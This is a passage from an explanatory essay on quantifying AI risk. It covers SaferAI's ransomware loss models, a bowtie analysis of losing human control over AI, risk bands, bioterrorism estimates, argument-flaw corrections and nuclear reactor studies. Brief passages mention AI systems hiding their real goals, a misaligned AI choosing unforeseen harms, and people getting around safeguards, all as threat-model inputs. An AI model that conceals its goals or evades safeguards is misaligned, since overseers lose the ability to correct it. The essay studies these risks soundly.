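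For the chance of success, they used a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics from the research organization MITRE. An attack succeeds only if every necessary tactic does, such as collecting the data (90%), controlling the malware remotely (90%) and disrupting the firm (80%). All the steps together have a 6.4% chance of success. The expected loss is then

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

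The inputs are public, so anyone can check them. The model implies about 13 successful attacks per group each year, while its source records for two ransomware brands, LockBit and RansomHub, suggest three to six per affiliate. An affiliate may be one person or a whole group, so the comparison is loose. The $550,000 average ransom is a 2025 figure of $106,000 multiplied by the previous year's ratio of mean to median ransom demands, about five. Using a ratio of two, roughly the ratio for ransom payments by firms of all sizes, would lower the damage per attack by about an eighth.

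The $102 million is also a product of most likely values, and such a product is usually below the mean when the ranges are skewed. For quantities without a natural maximum, the model uses a *PERT distribution*, a bounded curve with a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b. Its mean is (a + 4m + b)/6. For the number of groups, m is 10. Limits of 0 and 70 give a 95th percentile of about 40, as in the table, and a mean of (0 + 4 × 10 + 70)/6 ≈ 18.

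*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the companion paper that sets out the general approach, describes one test of the expert review. The researchers falsified three of the 12 probabilities in a model and sent it to a cybersecurity expert. The expert, who knew in advance that some values might be false, objected to all three but called two of them only a little high. A reviewer without that warning might have missed those two.

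### From benchmark scores to attackers' success

The next step is to estimate how each factor changes when attackers have an AI system of a given ability. Murray and colleagues measured ability with two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which is based on real software flaws for which companies paid rewards. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked about five from each benchmark. For each task, experts estimated the value of a factor if that task were the hardest one the attackers' AI could reliably solve.

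This lets an analyst estimate the risk of a new model as soon as its benchmark scores are known. But some of the links between scores and risk are weak. The risk model uses Cybench to predict the size of ransom payments because a few Cybench puzzles involve cryptography, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that both benchmarks probably have little to do with ransoms. They also had no benchmark for social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving attackers access.

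Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited gave estimates for the ransomware model, in two rounds under the IDEA protocol. Each had to give about 50 best guesses with ranges. One gave a value three times lower than the figure without AI, and another gave the same answer for every task linked to a factor. To reduce the work, the researchers left out steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success.

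SaferAI estimated that consulting human experts on one risk model costs about $10,000 and takes about eight weeks. For the other eight risk models, the researchers therefore replaced the experts with the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which played five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds.

### Drawing one expert at a time

The program fits a beta distribution to each probability and a PERT distribution to each quantity. It then picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values together. For the ransomware results below, it repeated this second step 100,000 times.

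Each draw uses only one expert's answers, which keeps that expert's estimates together. Suppose one expert expects 10 successful attacks a year that cost $1 million each, and another expects 30 that cost $3 million each. Their expected losses are $10 million and $90 million, an average of $50 million. If the program chose an expert separately for each estimate, the average would be 20 × $2 million = $40 million. However, the model samples independently from each of an expert's distributions, so it does not allow for an expert who thinks that more groups would attack if success were more likely.

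The program also samples only the unknown parameters and does not simulate chance events within each draw, as a nested simulation would. It therefore produces a distribution for the average annual loss, and the 95th percentile is a high estimate of that average, not the loss in a bad year.

Leaving out chance variation in the number of attacks matters little for ransomware. With an average of 128 successful attacks a year, a single year's count would typically differ from the average by only about 9%, if the attacks are independent. The omission would matter much more for a rare, costly attack on a power grid, because most years would have no loss.

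### Estimated losses with AI

In seven of the nine models, the mean expected loss was higher with the AI of October 2025 than without AI, and it rose most for phishing. AI able to solve the hardest benchmark tasks raised the estimates further. The table gives the AI-simulated experts' results for ransomware against small firms, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Most likely value | AI of October 2025 | AI that solves the hardest tasks |
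|---|---|---|
| Groups | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per group per year | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Chance of success | 1.6% (0.4–15%) | 4.4% (1.3–18%) |
| Expected annual loss | $103 million ($9 million–$1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million–$2.9 billion) |

The 1.6% chance of success with AI can't be compared with the 6.4% chance without it, so the two figures are not evidence that AI makes attackers less successful. The 6.4% is the product of the most likely values for each step. The 1.6% is the peak of the simulated distribution, which is low because the distribution has a long upper tail. Multiplying the most likely values for the AI of October 2025 gives 11%, or 4% if the payment of a ransom counts as a step.

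The most likely loss is misleading for the same reason. If the expected annual loss were lognormal with the ranges in the table, its mean would be about $450 million with the AI of October 2025 and about $780 million with the more capable AI.

Murray and colleagues report that the distributions widened with capability in almost all the models. The ransomware model's distribution also widened in dollars, but the loss became less uncertain relative to its size. The 95th percentile is about 200 times the 5th in the first column and about 100 times the 5th in the second.

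The two exceptions were espionage and ransomware against large firms, where the mean fell with the AI of October 2025. The simulated experts explained this partly by saying that unreliable tools would slow skilled attackers down. The fall is also partly an artefact, because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges for the world with AI than for the world without it. Greater confidence alone can therefore make risk appear to fall. For example, if the PERT distribution for the number of groups changes from a most likely value of 10, with limits of 0 and 70, to a most likely value of 12, with limits of 5 and 25, the most likely value rises by a fifth but the mean falls from 18 to 13.

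No single factor explained the increases across the nine models. Murray and colleagues credited each factor according to the logarithm of its growth, so two factors that both double get equal credit. By this measure, the number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause, partly because the simulated experts expected that more attempts would attract the police.

All these results describe AI systems that are now out of date. For sabotage of a large power utility, the simulated experts assumed that AI could not yet give meaningful help with sophisticated exploits. This was no longer true six months later, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. SaferAI's researchers have said they are adding evidence from simulated networks, records of AI behaviour and incident reports. Until they publish new estimates, the figures for AI that solves the hardest tasks are the closest available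 for current systems. But the scale ends at those tasks, so two systems that solve them all get the same estimate even if one is far more dangerous.

### AI models as estimators

Human and simulated experts both estimated the ransomware model, so their estimates can be compared directly. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups or the damage, were up to 70% lower.

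Expected loss is a product of several quantities, so errors in them multiply. If the number of groups, the attempts and the damage were each 50% lower, the expected loss would be an eighth as large. If each were 70% lower, it would be about a 37th as large. This helps explain why the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as high as the simulated one. The mean of the human experts' distribution was above its 75th percentile. In a lognormal distribution, that requires the 5th and 95th percentiles to each differ from the median by at least a factor of nine.

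Nobody knows the true values, so the disagreement does not show that the humans were right. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* attributes much of the gap to doubts about the benchmark. The AI estimator reasonably treated success at competition puzzles as weaker evidence that a model would be useful in a real attack than the humans did.

Other differences between the simulated and human experts are harder to defend. The simulated experts sometimes expected less help from an AI that could solve a harder task, although by definition it could also solve the easier ones. They disagreed with one another less than the humans did, but one model simulated all five, so they share its knowledge and errors and their agreement is weak evidence. Their extreme estimates also did not grow steadily as capability rose, while the humans' did.

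These estimators make it practical to fill in thousands of values and to show which assumptions matter most. But eight of the nine published results depend on them, and only one human expert reviewed their answers. The ransomware comparison suggests that the other eight models could understate the loss by a large factor, but one comparison is not enough to calculate a correction.

### Averages in place of extreme losses

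Murray and colleagues name tail risk as a limitation of their method. Experts give a range for the average damage per attack, not for the damage from individual attacks. If they get the average right, the expected loss is right too, even when single losses are heavy-tailed. But few people can judge such an average, and the companion paper concludes that the method probably underestimates the total when the tail is heavy. It recommends modelling extreme losses separately.

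The bounded distributions add to the problem. In the invented example of two events in five years, each causing at least $1 billion in damage, the three possible tail indices gave mean severities of $2.9 billion, $6.0 billion and $24.1 billion with losses capped at $1 trillion. Suppose an expert instead put the mean severity between $2 billion and $10 billion, most likely $3 billion, and the analyst used these three values to define a PERT distribution. Its mean would be $4 billion. At 0.5 events a year, the expected annual loss would be $2 billion instead of $5.5 billion, and no simulation could draw a mean severity of $24.1 billion because the distribution stops at $10 billion.

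The ransomware model also treats each attack as a separate event with one victim. If a flaw in widely used software let attackers hit 50,000 firms at once, at $0.8 million each, the total loss would be $40 billion. If that happened once in 100 years on average, it would add $400 million a year to the expected loss, about four times the $102 million calculated without AI.

Murray and colleagues checked part of their result against real totals. If everyone in the ransomware business earned as much per person as the modelled groups, worldwide ransom payments would be about $600 million a year. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis put the 2024 total at $813 million. This supports the model's figures for the number of attacks and the ransoms paid, but ransoms are only a fifth of the modelled damage. The comparison is also little help in checking extreme losses, because most years have none.

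### Missing links and missing routes

The models leave out several connections between factors, such as how the number of attackers relates to their chance of success. If the two rise together, leaving out their covariance makes the estimated loss too low.

The model assigns zero probability to routes that the modellers did not think of. Risk analysts often include a *leak term*, an extra probability for all other routes to the same outcome. A leak term makes little difference when the listed routes are likely to work. Two independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 19% chance of success, and a leak of 0.1% barely changes that. But if the listed routes have a combined chance of only 0.1%, the same leak roughly doubles it. Omitting the leak term is therefore most serious for attacks with a very low modelled probability.

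The researchers made both omissions mainly for simplicity. Experts already had about 50 estimates to make, and linking the factors would have required them to estimate the strength of each link too. A poor estimate of a link could distort the results more than leaving the link out. The companion paper also argues that entirely new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. This is plausible for the expected number of attacks but less so for the expected loss, because a new kind of attack could do far more damage than the familiar ones.

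Two other simplifications probably make the estimates too high. The models assume that safeguards do not stop attackers from using any of an AI system's abilities, and that defenders do not improve their defences. Murray and colleagues justify the first assumption by pointing out that people still regularly get around safeguards, and the second by arguing that attackers adopt AI faster than defenders. Taken together, all these omissions could make the estimates either too high or too low.

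### Should experts estimate the total directly?

In an online discussion of the models, one critic argued that it would be more accurate to describe an AI system to cybersecurity experts and ask them to estimate the annual damage. The experts could then use whatever they know about the system, including things that benchmark scores do not capture. They could also allow for attacks surging once they become profitable, defenders spending more in response, and governments stepping in if losses become very large. The critic considered these effects more important than precise estimates of each step.

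SaferAI's researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier and that older elicitation research supports breaking a quantity into parts. A detailed model also shows where the risk comes from, unlike a single total. The researchers agreed that their fixed model handles reactions by attackers and defenders badly, but doubted that experts could reliably account for those reactions in their heads.

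The researchers also said that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. The critic objected that this is a poor reason to prefer such questions. Experts who agree on every step but disagree on the total must disagree about how the steps combine, the critic argued, and the modeller's choice of formula hides that disagreement. The researchers answered that experts asked about a total may be imagining different scenarios, in which case some of their disagreement is only apparent.

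The critic is right that a formula can hide uncertainty, but the two approaches are compatible, and SaferAI hopes to use direct estimates to calibrate the detailed ones. If the same experts gave a total of $1 billion when asked directly and $100 million when working through the model's steps, the gap would suggest that the model leaves out something they consider important or that they have not thought through the steps, either of which would be worth knowing before using the figure.

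### A bowtie analysis of losing control

Models of cyberattacks can draw on a long record of attacks without AI. A quantitative analysis from June 2026 covers a harm with no such record, the loss of human control over advanced AI by 2070. It uses a *bowtie diagram*, which shows several threats on the left leading to one central event, and that event leading to several consequences on the right. Barriers on each path can stop a threat or limit a consequence.

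Each threat's probability is its starting probability multiplied by the chance that every barrier fails. An AI system that hides its real goals, for example, has a starting probability of 20%. Its three barriers fail with probabilities of 60%, 50% and 45%, so this threat contributes 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.45 = 2.7%. The probabilities for the six threats add up to about 12.4%. The analysis then gives each input a *triangular distribution*, which is defined by a lowest, a most likely and a highest value. In 1,000 simulations, the median probability was 12.8% and the 90% interval was 11.3% to 14.4%.

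That interval is much too narrow. The simulation draws every input independently, so high values for some inputs usually offset low values for others. Setting only the six starting probabilities to their lowest values together gives a result of about 8%, and setting them to their highest gives about 18%. Moving all the inputs together gives 4% or 30%. The inputs are likely to be linked to some extent, because the same barriers appear on several paths. If techniques for keeping AI systems aligned with human goals fail against one threat, they will probably fail against the others.

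The inputs are also less well founded than the interval suggests. They come from published surveys and reports, but for many barriers, according to the analysis, no source gives the figure, so it had to be inferred.

The right side of the diagram uses a severity score from 1 to 10 instead of a loss. Economic breakdown scores 7 and human extinction scores 10, so extinction counts as only 1.4 times as bad. An analyst cannot compare an expected score on this scale with the cost of a safeguard.

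The analysis reports an expected severity of 1.85 if control is lost, and concludes that mitigation would work in most cases. But its formula for the score already includes the 12.8% probability of losing control. Without that probability, the six consequences add up to about 14, which is above the top of the scale because several could happen together. The score is low mostly because the analysis treats losing control as unlikely, so it is not evidence that the later barriers work.

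### Orders of magnitude and expected deaths

According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) avoid precise results by placing each scenario in a ten-level risk matrix, using likelihood and severity bands that span orders of magnitude. Severity ranges from marginal to globally catastrophic. To estimate likelihood, they multiply the chance that a capability exists by the chance that someone misuses it if it exists and the chance that the misuse causes harm.

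Bands are reasonable for ranking scenarios when experts cannot justify a more exact number, but they give only a rough expected loss. Suppose a scenario has an annual probability between 0.1% and 1% and would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion. Its expected loss is between $10 million and $1 billion a year. Multiplying the midpoints of the two bands on a logarithmic scale gives $100 million, while multiplying the ordinary midpoints, 0.55% and $55 billion, gives about $300 million. Neither method works for a top band with no upper limit, because it has no midpoint.

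Luca Righetti's estimate for biological attacks, in *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, starts from a hypothetical test result, such as a finding that AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can make a pathogen as complex as influenza. John Halstead and Righetti have applied a similar approach to computer worms that use AI.

The estimate of 12,000 additional deaths a year, described earlier, therefore assumes that AI provides that much help. To get an unconditional expected loss, an analyst has to multiply the estimate by the probability that this assumption is true. If that probability were 20%, the expected number of additional deaths would be 2,400 a year. The Active Site experiment suggests a low probability for models from mid-2025, but current models are more capable.

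The result also depends on the average number of deaths per epidemic, which is about 1.4 million in the earlier figures. If that average leaves out a 1-in-1,000 chance that an epidemic kills a billion people, the true average is 2.4 million and the estimate of additional deaths rises from 12,000 to about 20,000 a year.

| Calculation | Rate | Severity | Tail | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's cyberattack models | Attackers × attempts × chance of success | Average dollars per successful attack | Bounded; no separate model of extreme losses | Keeps each expert's answers together; otherwise mostly independent |
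| Bowtie analysis | Probability of losing control by 2070 | Score from 1 to 10 | Score stops at 10 | Barriers and threats independent |
| Wisakanto and colleagues' bands | Broad probability band | Broad harm band | Depends on how the top band is valued | Each step conditional on the one before |
| Righetti's bioterrorism estimate | Annual chance of an epidemic | Expected deaths | Depends on the average deaths per epidemic | Conditional on a stated level of AI help |

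None of these calculations estimates the rate of AI-related events that each cause at least $1 billion in damage, which the invented example needs. A ransomware attack that costs $0.8 million is far below that threshold, even if 128 happen every year. SaferAI's model of sabotage against a large power utility comes closest, because a single success could cause billions of dollars in direct losses. Multiplying the model's first three factors would give a rate for one kind of billion-dollar event, but that rate would cover only the attack route in the model and would rely on inputs from simulated experts.

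## Missing scenarios, wrong models and unknown probabilities

An analyst can treat every listed uncertainty correctly and still get the wrong answer, because the calculation may leave out an important cause of harm, rely on a mistaken theory or contain an arithmetic error. Such flaws matter most when the calculated risk is very small.

### The chance that the calculation is wrong

A calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable*. The full probability of a catastrophe is

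P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed).

In their example, scientists calculate a risk of one in a billion. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk is one in a thousand if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million, so the total is about a thousand times the calculated figure. An even smaller calculated risk would hardly change that total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^(−40). Under the same assumptions about flaws, the total would still be one in a million.

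Doubt about the argument raises the risk estimate, even if a flaw could just as well mean that the true risk is lower, because the true risk can be at most one in a billion below an estimate of one in a billion but can be far more than that above it.

For common events, the correction is small. In the invented example of two events in five years, each causing at least $1 billion in damage, the mean rate is 0.5 events a year. A one in a thousand chance that the true rate is ten times as high adds less than 0.005 events a year. For extinction, the correction can make up most of the expected loss. If extinction counts as a loss of $80 quadrillion, as before, a calculated chance of one in 100 million per year contributes $0.8 billion a year. Using the same values as before, a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed and a one in a thousand annual chance of extinction if it is, raises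 that to about $81 billion a year.

### Where the two numbers come from

Retraction rates give some evidence of how often arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that biomedical journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction, so the true share of flawed papers is probably higher.

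Longer calculations have more steps that could be wrong. Before a particle collider called RHIC opened in the United States, physicists put the chance that it would create a dangerous form of matter at less than 2 in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

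The argument did have a flaw, because it ignored observer selection, and nobody noticed until the collider had been running for five years. However, the corrected estimate was lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. Other errors have been more harmful. In 1954, American weapon designers expected a nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had left out the reactions of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

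The risk if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate, and Ord and colleagues accept that nobody has much idea what it is. A natural choice is the probability the analyst would have given without the argument, but for AI that probability is disputed. The estimates described earlier, 20% from the concerned specialists and 0.12% from the sceptics, would give corrections that differ by a factor of more than 150.

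The blog Reflective Altruism, in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, objects more generally to assigning a small but significant probability to an extreme claim without substantial new evidence. If the stakes are high enough, an invented probability of 1% can justify almost any action.

Ord and colleagues partly avoid this problem by working backwards from an acceptable loss, which still requires a judgement but makes it explicit. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running a collider that could kill all 6.5 billion people then alive. The chance of a flaw multiplied by the risk if there is one must then be below 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 10,000, the risk given a flaw must be below 0.15%, and whoever wants to run the collider should explain why it is that low.

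They also answer the worry that this reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that it is harmless. Without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel. For AI, people have described plausible mechanisms, so the risks do not generally cancel. But delaying a new model can also carry risks, for example if it would have found dangerous software flaws before attackers did.

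A second, independent argument for safety reduces the correction needed for possible flaws in the first. If each argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Two AI safety arguments that rely on the same test results would not provide this protection.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The nuclear industry offers a historical test of calculated probabilities for accidents that had never happened. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) estimated both the probability and the consequences of a reactor core melting. An official report in 1957 had estimated only the consequences, because estimating the probability was thought impossible.

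Commercial reactors had never had a core melt, so the study team could not estimate the rate from past melts. By 1978 the largest reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years, for which the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 100 per reactor per year. The team instead divided the reactor into components with known or estimated failure rates. They used *event trees*, which follow an initial fault forward to its possible outcomes, and *fault trees*, which trace a failure back to the combinations of faults that could cause it.

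The commission's press release put the chance that a reactor accident would kill a given person living near a plant at one in five billion per year. After critics attacked the study, the commission asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) concluded that they could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that the error ranges were much too narrow.

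Lewis and colleagues found that some of the study's errors understated the risk and others overstated it. Its treatment of single causes that disable several safety systems at once was weak, and the reviewers doubted its conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. But it did not account for operators improvising during an accident, and many of its inputs were deliberately cautious. The reviewers also pointed out that no set of event trees can be mathematically complete. An analyst can only give good reasons to think that the omitted sequences contribute little.

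In January 1979 the commission's chairman told Congress that the commission no longer considered the study's estimate of the overall risk reliable, though it still supported the method (Hendrie, 1979). Its staff could use the results to compare designs, but anyone comparing nuclear power with other risks had to mention how hard it is to be confident in estimates far below what experience supports.

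Two months later, an accident destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The study had identified small leaks of coolant and operator error as important causes of meltdowns, according to a history by the NRC. Lewis and colleagues had already complained that the commission's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding. The study's ranking of dangers was therefore useful even though its estimate of the overall probability was unreliable.

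It is less clear whether that probability was too low, because a single accident is compatible with an expected number of accidents anywhere between about 0.05 and 4.7. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* found it most likely that the study's mean was 12 times too high and its error range 13 times too narrow. According to *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper named after the study's report number, the electricity industry's research institute thought the range was perhaps too narrow, but not necessarily by much.

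### What a list of scenarios leaves out

AI risk modellers disagree about how much of the danger their scenarios cover. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, warns that many current methods may give only a lower bound on total risk because they model a small selection of scenarios. Nobody has an objective test of when a selection is large enough.

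A method that ecologists use to count fish can give a rough estimate of how many scenarios are missing. Suppose two teams independently list ways that AI could cause a billion-dollar loss. One finds 40, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios, so it probably found about half of all of them, which suggests a total of 60. The two lists contain 50 different scenarios, so about ten are missing. In practice, both teams would have read the same papers, so their lists would overlap more than independent lists would, and the method would underestimate the number missing. It also doesn't estimate how much damage the missing scenarios could do.

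Jackson and colleagues argue that a lower bound may be good enough for choosing between safeguards, but that showing a system is below a risk threshold requires an upper bound. The reactor study supports this distinction. But leaving out scenarios can also change the ranking of safeguards. Suppose a model includes cyberattacks, with an expected loss of $2 billion a year, but leaves out accidents, with an expected loss of $5 billion a year. One safeguard halves the losses from attacks, and another reduces both kinds of loss by a fifth. In the model, the first looks better because it prevents $1 billion a year and the second prevents only $0.4 billion. With accidents included, the second is better because it prevents $1.4 billion a year.

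### Writing and pricing imagined disasters

One response is to produce new scenarios systematically. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides catastrophic events into those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those nobody has imagined yet. It proposes that one group write detailed accounts of imagined disasters and that insurance underwriters then estimate how often each would happen and what it would cost. Repeating the process moves events from the unimagined category to the imagined one.

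Their model is an exercise under the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. In a data call, the government asks insurers to suppose that a car bomb containing radioactive caesium explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. It specifies the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind, which carries the caesium about 10 kilometres. Insurers estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and workers' injuries.

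The exercise does not estimate the probability of the attack, so it produces a stress scenario. Carpenter and colleagues want underwriters to estimate the frequency as well, which is much harder. An insurer can look up which Atlanta buildings it covers, but it has no similar list for estimating how often such a bomb would explode.

The combined estimate adds the observed and the imagined events:

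expected annual loss = observed rate × observed mean loss + sum of (estimated rate × estimated loss) over the imagined events.

In the invented example, an observed rate of 0.4 events a year and an assumed mean loss of $3 billion give an expected annual loss of $1.2 billion. Suppose underwriters then consider three imagined disasters, and expect a $50 billion loss once in 100 years, a $300 billion loss once in 500 years, and a $1 trillion loss once in 2,000 years. These add $0.5 billion, $0.6 billion and $0.5 billion, which raises the expected annual loss to $2.8 billion.

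Carpenter and colleagues compare the combined estimate with that of an analyst who uses only history but has some probability π of noticing each imagined danger anyway. On average, that analyst misses a share 1 − π of the imagined losses. If π is 25%, the analyst's estimate is $1.6 billion, $1.2 billion lower than the combined one.

The gap between the two estimates does not measure how far either is from the truth. Adding positive terms always raises the total, but the higher figure is more accurate only if the underwriters' estimates are good enough. Carpenter and colleagues assume that errors in the estimated losses average zero. That would be false if underwriters were as likely to overstate a loss tenfold as to understate it tenfold, because the average estimate would then be about five times the true loss.

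The comparison also assumes a fairly naive analyst. Someone who fits a Pareto curve to past losses already allows for disasters larger than any on record, so adding losses from the three imagined disasters to the $5.5 billion calculated from the three possible tail indices would probably count some losses twice.

The mathematical model also assumes that events arrive independently at constant rates, that average losses are finite, and that the scenarios do not overlap. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that one attack may lead to others, and that a misaligned AI system might deliberately choose a kind of harm that people had not imagined. They therefore suggest keeping some scenarios secret, which would make those scenarios harder for outsiders to check.

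Details in a scenario help an insurer estimate the loss, but each one makes the exact event less likely. A radioactive bomb somewhere in a large American city is more likely than one at a particular street corner at a particular hour, which is almost impossible. Underwriters need to know which class of events the scenario represents before they can estimate a rate.

Separating scenario writers from underwriters should help keep vivid stories from inflating the total, because the underwriters have no stake in a story and can give it a very low frequency. This fails if the underwriters are as alarmed as the writers. A scenario may still be useful without a reliable estimate of its expected loss. For example, if it shows that an attacker would need access to a particular kind of laboratory, a government can guard those laboratories.

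### Belief and plausibility

Underwriters may feel unable to give a single probability for an imagined disaster. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a May 2026 brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) recommends two other quantities. They are *belief*, the strength of the evidence that the event will happen, and *plausibility*, which is one minus the strength of the evidence that it will not.

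Lohn explains belief and plausibility with a die that has a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen. Only one side certainly has a star, so the belief in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so the plausibility is 4/6. If rolling a star costs $6 billion, the expected loss is between $1 billion and $4 billion. A single estimate requires an assumption about the hidden sides. If stars are as common on them as on the visible sides, the chance of rolling a star is 1/3. If each hidden side is equally likely to be a star or a blank, the chance is 5/12.

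For AI, Lohn divides an expert's opinion into certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance, which add up to 100%. An expert who gives a probability of 25% may have strong evidence on both sides, with 25% for, 75% against and no ignorance. Another expert who gives 25% may know very little, with 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance. More research is much more likely to change the second expert's mind.

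Combining opinions is harder. Suppose two experts with independent evidence assign weights of 0.15 and 0.20 to a catastrophe that would cost $100 billion, and the rest of their weight to no catastrophe. Their agreement on a catastrophe has weight 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, and their agreement on no catastrophe has weight 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. *Dempster's rule* discards the conflict and rescales the rest, while *Yager's rule* treats it as ignorance.

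| Rest of each opinion | Rule | Belief | Plausibility | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% | $32–100 billion |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% | $3–32 billion |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% | $4.2 billion |

The same two opening answers can therefore give a belief of 3% or 32%. The last column uses belief and plausibility as limits on the probability. Lohn warns that this is not always valid after combining judgments from experts who disagree.

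Dempster's rule can also give absurd results, as the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed. Suppose one investigator is 99% sure that an attack caused an outage, another is 99% sure that a faulty update did, and each gives the remaining 1% to a hardware fault. The hardware fault is the only cause that both consider possible, so the rule assigns it 100%.

Lohn acknowledges such paradoxes and accepts that experts may be no better at judging belief than at judging probability. His main aim is clearer communication. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability but also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe. The second question would have made the Delphi survey easier to interpret, because a 10% answer could have reflected either detailed evidence or almost none.

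### Sets of priors and probability boxes

An analyst can also get a range by keeping every prior they cannot rule out and reporting the lowest and highest expected losses those priors give. For the die, the analyst would keep every possible number of stars from one to four, so the range is again 1/6 to 4/6. Unlike belief and plausibility, the results are always limits on ordinary probabilities, and the analyst updates each prior separately with Bayes' theorem.

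With the partial priors described earlier, two events in five years gave mean rates between 0.25 and 0.7 a year. If the tail index is between 0.7 and 1.5 and the loss cap is $1 trillion, the expected annual loss is between $0.7 billion and $17 billion. More data would usually narrow this range, but not if the set of priors were too broad. If an analyst kept one prior that put all its probability on the die having one star and another that put it all on four, the full range would remain after a thousand rolls.

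A *probability box* sets an upper and a lower limit on the exceedance curve and allows any curve between them. The earlier outage calculation was an example, because the damage from each outage could lie anywhere between two values.

For the invented example, suppose an analyst is willing to state only that between 3% and 20% of events cost more than $10 billion, that between 0.1% and 4% cost more than $100 billion, and that none costs more than $1 trillion. The areas under the lowest and highest possible curves, in billions of dollars, are

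1 + 9 × 0.03 + 90 × 0.001 ≈ 1.4 and 10 + 90 × 0.2 + 900 × 0.04 = 64.

At 0.5 events a year, the expected annual loss is between $0.7 billion and $32 billion. The analyst did not have to choose a Pareto or any other curve, but the box includes some strange ones. The expected loss reaches the upper limit only if every event costs exactly $10 billion, $100 billion or $1 trillion.

### Choosing within the range

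Many Bayesians object that a decision still requires one number. Suppose a safeguard halves the event rate and costs $4 billion a year. It is worth buying if the expected annual loss is above $8 billion, but the probability box gives a range that includes values above and below that threshold. Anyone who decides whether to buy the safeguard still acts as if the loss were on one particular side of it.

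They also argue that ranges can lead people to turn down guaranteed gains. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if the die shows a star and another pays $1 if it does not. The chance of a star may be as low as 1/6, and the chance of no star as low as 2/6, so a cautious person might refuse to pay 40 cents for either ticket. Yet buying both would cost 80 cents and guarantee $1.

Defenders of ranges reply that the same person would buy both tickets if offered them together. The person loses out only when the offers come separately and they do not plan ahead. Defenders add that a single number can give a false impression of knowledge, and that some decisions do not need one. For example, every value in the range justifies buying a safeguard that costs $0.2 billion a year, and none justifies one that costs $20 billion.

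The buyer needs a rule for prices in between, and the table compares several. *Regret* is the difference between the result of a choice and the best result available.

| Rule | Highest annual price worth paying | Decision at $4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Use the highest expected loss in the range | $16 billion | Buy |
| Minimize the largest possible regret | $8.2 billion | Buy |
| Weight the highest loss by 10% and the lowest by 90% | $1.9 billion | Do not buy |
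| Use the mean from three equally likely tail indices | $2.8 billion | Do not buy |
| Reject an option only if it is worse throughout the range | No single price | No answer |

At a price of $4 billion, for example, the largest regret is about $3.7 billion from buying, if the expected loss is at the bottom of the range, and $12 billion from not buying, if it is at the top.

A Bayesian can rightly answer that the choice of rule, or of a 10% weight, is as subjective as a prior, although a rule does separate the buyer's caution from the analyst's evidence. The more serious problem is that the cautious rules depend on the least certain part of the range. If the loss cap rises to $100 trillion and up to 4% of events might reach it, the rule that uses the highest loss would justify paying about $1 trillion a year for the same safeguard. For catastrophes without a defensible cap, a range helps show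 how little the evidence settles, but a weighted average gives more usable advice, as long as the analyst shows the weights.

### Checking a model without catastrophes

Forecasters can check flood models against actual floods, but they have no outcomes to check models of AI catastrophes against. Participants in the workshop on AI risk modelling did not agree on what should count as validation instead.

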